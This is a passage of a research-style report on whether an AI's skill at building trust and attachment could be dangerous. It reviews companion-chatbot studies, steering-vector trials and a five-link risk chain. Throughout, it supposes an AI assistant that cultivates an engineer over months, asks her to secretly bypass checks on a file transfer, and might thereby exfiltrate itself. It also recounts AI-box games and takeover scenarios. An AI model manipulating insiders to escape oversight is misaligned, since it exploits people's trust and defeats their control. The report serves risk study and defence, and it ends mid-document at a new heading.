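# Relationship-forming skill as a dangerous capability of advanced AI

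## The question and the terms it uses

Relationship-forming skill is the ability to build trust, attachment or loyalty in a person over repeated interactions. People vary in this skill, and so do the AI models that now hold long conversations with them. AI safety researchers, who study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have begun to ask whether a model with a great deal of this skill could be dangerous.

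Suppose an engineer at an AI company can approve changes to the servers that hold the company's most capable model. For eight months she has talked every day with an AI assistant, at first about code and later about her divorce, her sleep and her quarrels with her manager. The assistant keeps a record of all of it. One evening it asks her, as a favour, to approve a file transfer without the usual checks and to keep quiet about it. Do those eight months make her more likely to agree? If she agrees, how much damage can one person's approval do?

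In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third reported using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for this than apps built for companionship.

### What the skill is, and its neighbours

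Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A stranger with a good argument could persuade an engineer in ten minutes without forming a bond. Relationship-forming skill works over weeks or months, and it leaves the person ready to listen to the next request, whatever it is. An AI assistant can start asking the engineer about her divorce before it has any plan to request a file transfer.

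Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around a person's reasoning. The assistant would be manipulating the engineer if it waited until she was exhausted, or hinted that the company would delete it if she refused. A bond makes such tactics easier, but it can also influence her without them. The assistant could state its true reasons openly, and she could agree out of affection. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) counts only communication that misleads or manipulates as persuasion, so an honest request from a trusted assistant seems to fall outside its scope. This report uses "persuasion" in the wider sense, which includes such requests.

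Deception means producing a false belief, for instance that a colleague has already checked the transfer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides this skill into making believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect someone, and keeping track of what to withhold. An engineer can be deceived without feeling anything for the assistant. Coercion means using a threat. For instance, the assistant might threaten to tell her manager what she has confided unless she approves the transfer. The bond would have made this threat possible, since she told the assistant those things as a friend, but she would comply because of the threat, and only while it lasted.

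Flattery is narrower, meaning agreement and praise given for their effect. Language models are prone to a version of it. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, from October 2023, includes evidence that models tend to answer as though they share a user's stated views, and that larger models do this more than smaller ones. This may help a bond form, though many people enjoy flattery without trusting the flatterer.

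Relationship-seeking behaviour is what a model does to build a bond. Kirk and colleagues sort it into human-like cues (showing personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience) and relationship-building actions, such as gradually disclosing things about itself and showing investment in the user. This behaviour is easy to count in a transcript, but it is a poor measure of relationship-forming skill because a model can try hard to befriend people and still put them off.

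### Trust, attachment and loyalty

Everyday speech runs these together, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

Trust means relying on someone's word. The engineer trusts the assistant if she runs the code it gives her without reading every line. She can trust it this way, as people trust a good map, and feel nothing when the company replaces it with another product.

Attachment is a felt bond that shows in distress at separation, reliance, and the wish to return. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by how sad people felt when conversations with a model ended. They also measured whether people felt understood, relied on the model, and felt comfortable telling it personal things. Their measure of reliance includes acting on the model's advice, which is close to trust, so even careful studies do not cleanly separate reliance from trust. They also borrow psychology's distinction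 between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a person may keep seeking out conversations that she enjoys less and less.

Loyalty is willingness to make a sacrifice or break a rule for the sake of the AI or its goals, and the favour requires it. A questionnaire can record attachment, but loyalty only shows when people have something to lose. Someone who says she would miss the assistant may not be willing to risk her job for it. People are often fond of colleagues for whom they would never falsify a record, while soldiers and civil servants make heavy sacrifices for institutions they do not much like. So even solid evidence that people become attached to AI models does not show whether they are loyal to them.

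### Capability, propensity and control

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished such tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to apply its abilities harmfully. The distinction is between capability (what a model can do when it tries) and propensity (how often it does so without being told to). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines propensity as how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine control.

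In the engineer's case, capability means whether the assistant could win her loyalty if someone instructed it to, and propensity means whether it tries to do so unprompted. A model that never tries may still have the capability. Efficacy is how much an attempt at influence changes what she believes or does. A model that tries to win affection in every conversation but never succeeds has high propensity and low efficacy.

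Shevlane and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Their examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and disruption on the scale of a war between states. Relationship-forming skill could hardly meet that standard alone. But the researchers expect the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities, and they note that users or other people can sometimes supply the ones a model lacks. For example, an engineer with approval rights could give a model access to a server it can't break into.

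Developers turn such judgements into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has one for harmful manipulation. An alert threshold is a lower test result that indicates a model may soon reach a capability threshold.

The engineer is an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, secrets or decisions. Shevlane and colleagues list insiders (including staff and contractors), outsiders and the model itself as sources of danger to a powerful model. A model that used relationship-forming skill to act through an insider would combine two of these sources.

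Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it almost identically but adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead treats human control as a matter of degree, which can erode for one person or for humanity as a whole, and emphasizes what humans can no longer do rather than what AI systems can do. Under the narrower definition, one improper file transfer is a security breach. It could become a loss of control if the files were the model itself and copies of it ended up running where nobody at the company could reach them.

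The assistant might ask for the favour to serve its own aims or someone else's. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, and such an assistant might seek the transfer for its own ends. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI that serves their aims. In that case, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service directs the assistant, much as a spy agency directs an officer who recruits sources. The engineer might see the same messages in both cases, but the standard classification of risks, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), places influence and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The two risks also need different remedies, because training a model to have better aims does little against a government that trains its own model.

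The skill also has good uses, and having it is not a fault in a model. A pupil works harder for a tutor she trusts, and a patient tells more to a nurse who seems to care. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare and education. Trying to train the skill out altogether would probably make a model a worse tutor. Kirk and colleagues list benefits that other researchers have put forward for AI companionship: better mood, advice without judgement, less loneliness and relief from suicidal thoughts. They add that the psychological consequences remain hotly contested.

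### Where the worry came from

The idea that an AI might win over its guards is older than current models. People first explored it through thought experiments and role-play. That early work explains why people came to ask the question, but it provides very little evidence about current models.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, grew tired of hearing that a dangerous AI could simply be sealed in a computer with one text channel to its makers, so he proposed a test. He would play the AI, a sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the March test and $20 in the July one. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. He then wrote rules for later attempts. The AI's player could not offer real-world rewards, the release had to be voluntary,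 and neither side could ever reveal what they had said to each other.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, with people who offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. As he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he won one, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three releases in five games. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy rule means that nobody else can examine how he won. A human played the AI in every game. The games also bear more on persuasion in one sitting than on relationships, since a gatekeeper had only hours to form any bond. Yudkowsky's rules gave the gatekeeper sole authority over the release. He set aside the possibility that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, a case closer to the insider problem than the gatekeeper's.

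The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the idea more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom counted social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking to take over the world. The AI could use it to escape human control, gain support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. The objection has less force against the engineer's case, which requires no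 superpower, since human recruiters with ordinary social skills have talked insiders into doing worse.

By 2023 researchers had moved from discussing the worry philosophically to listing capabilities to test. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, compiled a table of dangerous capabilities. Under persuasion and manipulation, they included convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, "including unethical acts". Under self-proliferation, a model's ability to break out and sustain itself, they gave "suborning an engineer" as one possible route. The table has no entry for attachment or loyalty. The researchers also describe an early Google DeepMind test of steering a conversation, a game in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

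Official discussion of bonds began a few months later, in the UK government's discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its section on loss of control described a companion chatbot, built on the language model GPT-3, that "quickly built trust and intimacy" with users. One user called himself "happily retired from human relationships". The government added that such intimacy could be used to manipulate people. Gizmodo's article *AI Could Lull Humans Into a False Sense of Complacency* summed this up as "feigned intimacy", a phrase that does not appear in the passage. The passage cites one chatbot and one user's remark, and gives no example of a chatbot exploiting the intimacy. The government also judged that AI capabilities at the time were not sufficient to pose significant risks.

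Levy and colleagues describe a gap between two fields. Safety researchers have concentrated on technical sabotage, such as flaws hidden in code, and have tended to treat the human overseer as reliable. Social scientists have studied persuasion, but mostly its effect on public attitudes. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank, by risk, five scenarios in which an AI persuades staff at an AI company. Almost every scenario received every rank from first to last, largely because the researchers had different views of how well AI persuasion works in different settings.

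### The five links

For the engineer's favour to end in disaster, several things have to happen in order:

1. Bond: repeated conversation produces trust or attachment.
2. Influence: because of the bond, the model's requests and opinions carry more weight with her than they otherwise would.
3. Costly act: she does something for the model that could cost her dearly, or that breaks a rule.
4. Access: her position lets that act reach something that matters, past whatever checks surround it.
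5. Harm: the result is severe and hard to reverse, such as the theft of a powerful model, sabotage or loss of control.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(bond) × P(influence | bond) × P(costly act | influence) × P(access | costly act) × P(harm | access)

Each term after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. If every term were one half, the product would be about 3 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured all five terms for any model. A high value for one term does not make the product high. A model could form bonds with nearly everyone it talked to and still pose little danger of this kind if hardly anyone would break a rule for it. Bond, influence and costly act depend on the person and the model, while access depends mostly on the organisation.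 If every transfer needed two people's approval, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend for changes to the systems that run a high-risk model, the engineer's devotion would not be enough to move the files.

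## How people come to trust and feel attached to an AI

Many people already talk to AI models much as the engineer talks to her assistant. Among the UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 8 percent turned to AI weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4 percent did so daily. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have used it in these ways, and someone who works at an AI company is probably a heavy user. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite industry reports that roughly 3 percent of the very large number of conversations with general-purpose models are for emotional support. They also cite an analysis of Reddit's AI companionship community, which suggests that people mostly come to this kind of support unintentionally, while using products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

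### From conversation to bond

People bring social habits to anything that talks. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people are polite to computers, and even stereotype them, without thinking about it. The related habit of reading human traits into a program is called the ELIZA effect, after a simple chatbot from the 1960s. These habits seem to persist even when people know they are dealing with a machine. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers and companion chatbots, summarises earlier research in which users felt that a chatbot reciprocated their feelings even though they knew it was artificial.

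Self-disclosure builds on these habits. Strangers become friends partly by taking turns revealing things about themselves, starting small and becoming more personal. A laboratory version of this, the Fast Friends Procedure, produces some closeness between strangers in about 15 minutes. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran it in writing with 492 students in Germany. Each student answered eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small talk, while others got "deep talk", with questions about their most treasured memory or what they value in a friend. The students thought the exchange was live, but human volunteers or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers beforehand. At the end, students rated closeness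 by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

When students believed that every partner was human, they felt closer after deep talk with the AI's answers (4.48) than with the human answers (3.85). In small talk the human answers scored higher, 4.33 against 3.82, though that gap could be due to chance. The AI probably did better in deep talk because its answers were more revealing. They scored 38 on a count of words about the self, emotions and other people, against 32 for the human answers. Students felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and disclosed more in return, although the partner's disclosure accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in closeness. People hold back with strangers because confiding in them risks ridicule or worse, a risk a model doesn't face when it shares invented memories.

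In a companion experiment, Kleinert and colleagues told some students that their partner was an AI. These students wrote shorter answers and reported less closeness than students who thought they were writing to a human (3.72 against 4.17), but their closeness rose by about one step on the scale over the 15 minutes. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), where a language model wrote all the replies, telling people that the replies came from an AI made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest. People responded to how good and human-like the replies seemed. Telling people that they are talking to an AI therefore seems to do little to prevent early closeness.

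The German experiment has clear limits. All the answers came from six AI characters and six humans, and none of the answers could be adapted to what the student had just written. The researchers excluded people with mental health difficulties and studied only the opening of an acquaintance. They also tried to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the students handed over the maximum amount, and the results did not distinguish between the conditions. The experiment is therefore evidence only about closeness. Trust may simply come from a record of reliability, as with the engineer whose assistant has been right about her code for months.

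When people confide in an AI, they become attached more readily if its replies make them feel understood. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people recalled a recent emotional experience and then spent five minutes typing about it, either with an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or with another participant. Everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Those who talked to the AI, including people who had asked for a human, rated it as more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of them said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Fewer would choose the AI if the alternative were a friend or relative instead of a stranger.

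The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots don't give people the feeling of being known, and that they create no meaningful sense of connection "because, in the end, there's nothing there". UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that supports him on loneliness. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But people can grow attached to something that does them no good, so this result is less reassuring than it may sound.

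Availability makes the exchange easy to repeat. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop at which 13 researchers listed features that make AI emotionally powerful, including instant replies, steady kindness and a non-judgemental tone. An AI assistant doesn't get tired or say something sharp when it hears about the same divorce for the tenth time, as a friend eventually does. Participants in Shi and colleagues' studies expected a human partner to offer more emotional support than an AI, but also much more judgement, and both expectations strongly predicted which partner they chose. They also expected the AI to be better at keeping a confidence, which is questionable because its conversations are stored on a company's servers.

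Ease and support can reinforce each other. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people using AI companions, found that participants expressed dependency after disclosing their problems and receiving support. Some came to depend on the chatbot for advice. One was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

People can grow attached to an AI over months of continued conversation, and disrupting that continuity can hurt them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reviews earlier studies of Replika, a companion app, whose users described relationships that deepened in trust and self-disclosure over time. Attachment could form when people were distressed and isolated and the chatbot gave them emotional support and a sense of security. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which users felt distress, rejection or loss after disruptions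 to an established companion. Cheong and colleagues quote people who mourned a friend or a mother when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o. They also note that, in OpenAI's own data, casual users were indifferent to changes in a chatbot's tone or voice, while the heaviest 1 percent of users wanted its voice and personality to stay the same.

### A trial that controlled the dose

Interviews with Replika users cannot separate the effects of the chatbot's behaviour from the traits of the people who seek one out. To do that, researchers have to vary the AI's behaviour and randomly assign participants to the different versions. Kirk and colleagues did this, using a steering vector to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activations.

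A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies towards some trait:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues added the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and alter. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the vector's strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally, a positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it more formal and distant.

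To find the right list of numbers, they started with thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. For each pair, one can compute how far the vector tilts the model towards warmth:

tilt = log [P(warm reply with vector) / P(warm reply without)] − log [P(cold reply with vector) / P(cold reply without)]

Training adjusted the vector until adding it raised this quantity and subtracting it lowered the quantity. The researchers used a vector instead of instructing the model to be warm because a participant can undo an instruction by asking the model to "act more like a tool". In simulated tests, such requests shifted instructed models by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

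Along with warmth, the vector increased the model's sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model's general abilities held up well between λ = −1 and λ = +1, but its average sycophancy score rose steeply with λ, from 36.9 to 88.6 percent over a slightly wider range. Some of the results below may therefore reflect users' response to agreement as well as to friendliness.

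In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a subject (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The table gives the main differences found between people who talked to warm models (λ above zero) and those who talked to cold ones (λ below zero).

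| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.71 |
| Comfort in telling it personal things (self-disclosure) | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
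| AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.93 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 (may be chance) |

These shifts are modest on a 100-point scale, and they compare warm models with deliberately cold ones, so the gap between a warm model and an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller. The overall level of comfort with self-disclosure is more striking than these differences. It averaged 68.2 across all conditions, compared with 42 to 50 for the other markers of attachment, so people told even the cold models a good deal.

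Talking about emotional matters instead of policy also raised reliance by 8.61 points, three times as much as a warm model did, and the gap widened over the month. An assistant may gain more reliance by steering users towards their private lives than by only being friendlier.

People tend to exaggerate on questionnaires, so the researchers added a small behavioural test. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned nothing. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). Politeness may explain some of these goodbyes but probably not all, because the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. That comparison is only suggestive,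 since participants were not randomly divided between the month-long study and the single session. Warm models as a group also did not draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest model drew a surprising number.

Some of the effects seem to require repeated conversations. A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm model were no more likely than those who had talked to a cold one to want AI companionship or to believe that AI is conscious. After four weeks of daily conversations, both differences appeared. Most participants still thought AI was not truly conscious, but a few hours of conversation with one model had shifted beliefs about AI in general.

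As the model's warmth increased, engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = +0.5 and then fell. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks nearly human. A model that claims to have had a childhood and gushes at every message may put people off. An AI highly skilled at forming relationships would presumably notice this and hold back.

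### Wanting more and liking less

In the first session, participants rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold models. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the warm models slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Much of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming separation more than a steadily growing bond.

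The feeling of being understood, by contrast, fell by 1.70 points a week in every condition. It fell faster with warmer models, although people felt more understood by them throughout. This partly reconciles Epley's view with the experiments on five-minute conversations. People may feel understood at first and less so over time, but still be sorry to stop talking to the model.

Averages can hide opposite trends, so Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by individual changes in liking (how likeable and engaging they found the model) and wanting (separation distress). Both rose for 45.2 percent of participants and fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

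To express the risk, they borrowed a figure from medicine, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, so warmth added about 4 people in every 100 to the dependency group. It was 11, or about 9 in every 100, for a warm model and emotional conversation together compared with a cold model and political conversation. "Harm" is a strong word here because the classification depends on the direction of two trend lines, so someone whose lines barely slope falls into the same group as someone who is miserable without the model.

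Giving the model a memory had little effect on attachment in the trial, although participants easily noticed the memory. They rated models with memory at 83.6 for seeming to recall earlier conversations, and models without it at 33.0. Among people whose model had no memory, the warm versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a warm manner can apparently make a model seem to know the user. Shared history may matter more over eight months than over four weeks, or a consistent personality may matter more than remembered facts, but the trial does not support the idea that memory is the main source of attachment.

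The other null result is that people's wellbeing showed no lasting improvement that could explain their growing attachment. Warm models lifted people's mood slightly during conversations, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who talked about emotional matters ended up very slightly worse off emotionally than people who talked about policy.

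### How training can favour bonding

Developers can make a language model warmer without intending to. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually refine it with human feedback. People compare two replies to a message, or click to show whether they liked one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Almost all of these judgements concern a single reply or a short conversation, which is when warmth is most appealing, and raters cannot know how they will feel about it in a month. Over many thousands of ratings, the model drifts towards warmth, even if every rater and engineer cares only about good answers. Participants in the British trial found warm models no more helpful than cold ones, so greater helpfulness does not explain their extra appeal.

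Kirk and colleagues propose this as an explanation, but they did not test it by training models on ratings. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like their test model at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the λ that produced the most attachment. The trend could have other causes, such as companies deliberately making assistants friendlier for commercial reasons.

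Researchers at a workshop described by Cheong and colleagues mostly thought that training on human feedback contributed to emotional reliance by accident. They were less sure whether maximising engagement was accidental, since it can be a business goal or a side effect of trying to be helpful. The intent is clearer in some companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six major apps responded to a user's farewell with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics made people stay longer.

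### The OpenAI and MIT trial, and later studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other large month-long trial of this period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conditions combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and analysed more than 300,000 messages.

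None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper reported some effects of voice and topic, but the revision withdrew them. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in, and those who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more dependent on it. Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

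In the earlier version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that average dependence on the chatbot was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants used it for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, but individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28.

This trial and the British one conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth over a wide range, while Fang and colleagues varied the voice and the subject but used the same family of assistant to word the replies. Fang and colleagues' questions about emotional dependence probably also set a higher bar than asking whether someone was sad that the week's conversations had ended.

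Shi and colleagues also examined whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. (People could choose both.) This time, the type of conversation mattered. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal conversations and by 9.5 points among those assigned to open-ended ones, but it did not rise among those assigned to non-personal ones. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that personal talk caused the change, at least in people's stated preferences, though the researchers did not track whom people actually turned to.

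In the same analysis, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to prefer AI at the end. So were people who shared more of their problems. Of the 13 behaviours examined, only asking for personal information did not predict this preference. These are correlations, and people already inclined to confide will draw more sympathy from any chatbot. Still, they fit the idea that people become attached through how a chatbot responds when they confide in it, and that prying has little effect.

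Results from companion apps are also mixed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot every day for three weeks or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

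*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed existing Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study's length is much closer to the engineer's eight months than that of any of the trials. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those had given up chatbots. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but the correction is only as good as their model of who drops out. And because users were not assigned to use a companion, something else in their lives could have caused both the use and the decline.

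### Strong bonds in a few people

In the volunteer trials, ordinary adults who had not sought a companion became measurably more attached to a chatbot within a month, partly because of the chatbot's manner. Most did not become very attached. The engineer's case depends more on how many people form a bond strong enough to affect what they do, and average attachment is a poor guide to that number.

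An average rise of 6 points in separation distress could mean that everyone rose by 6 points, or that nine people in ten did not change and the tenth rose by 60. Only individual scores would show which had happened. If one user in a thousand formed an intense bond, a service with 100 million users would have 100,000 such cases, but a trial of 2,028 people would have about two, spread across its conditions and too few for any statistical test to detect.

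Another limit is that the experiments were short. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes of conversation, while talking to an assistant for half an hour a day for eight months comes to about 120 hours. Nobody can safely extend a four-week trend that far, especially since liking and wanting moved in opposite directions in the British trial. The experiments are also gentler than ordinary use. Researchers warn participants, monitor them and tell them when the study will end, and none of these models was trying to win anyone's loyalty.

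*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires on AI dependence with young adults' accounts of their own dependence and found that the two matched poorly. On average, participants disagreed with the items meant to detect dependence. Some may be less dependent than researchers fear, and others may not recognise dependence in themselves, so a low average score like the one in the OpenAI and MIT trial is only weak reassurance about the people with the highest scores.

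*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that studies intense bonds with chatbots by reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because people's conversations with chatbots are usually private. The team is also simulating long relationships, with one AI system playing the user. Court documents can show in detail how a harmless exchange became serious, but they cover only cases that ended in court, so they don't show how many similar relationships ended quietly or never caused trouble. Researchers can run thousands of simulated users, but they don't know whether these users grow attached in the way people do. The companies that run the chatbots hold the records that would show how common strong bonds are.

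## Whether attachment makes people act for an AI

Even those records would not show what a strongly attached user would do if the chatbot asked for something. For the engineer's case, a bond matters only if it makes her more likely to approve the file transfer than she would have been without it. That effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of the bond = P(act | request, bond) − P(act | same request, no bond)

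Researchers could measure whether attachment makes people act for an AI by randomly assigning only some people to form a bond with it, then having it ask everyone for the same thing. Some of the experiments below do part of this, but none does all of it. Most also measure small acts, such as giving up a minute or signing a form, which people will do out of politeness or curiosity. Neither motive would normally make them risk a job. The evidence is therefore ordered roughly by how much people sacrificed, from staying in a chat a little longer to going to prison.

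### Staying in the conversation

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. The audit of farewells mentioned earlier comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies put emotional pressure on the departing user, with rates from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. Four exchanges are hardly enough to form a relationship, so these five apps seem to pressure new users routinely.

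To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five replies copied from the apps. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

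| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

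All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell, but mostly not because of attachment. The most effective one made people curious. In questionnaires, the extra messages were associated with curiosity and anger, but not with guilt or enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one kept reassuring the chatbot while leaving.

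Among 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so an AI can influence people slightly without any bond. A bond might still add to that influence. This comparison can't rule that out, because ten extra minutes are too few to create one.

Pleading was the least effective tactic, and it put people off the app. But these people had used the chatbot for at most 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually arises between people who are already close. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that established users said their AI companions often expressed needs of their own, which made them feel responsible for the companion's wellbeing. Some comforted it even when its appeal felt unnatural. Cheong and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users felt obliged to look after the chatbot or appease it. Pleading may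 well work on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but this evidence comes from users' own accounts, with no comparison group. Warmth made no clear overall difference in the goodbye test run by Kirk and colleagues.

### Doing a favour after a week

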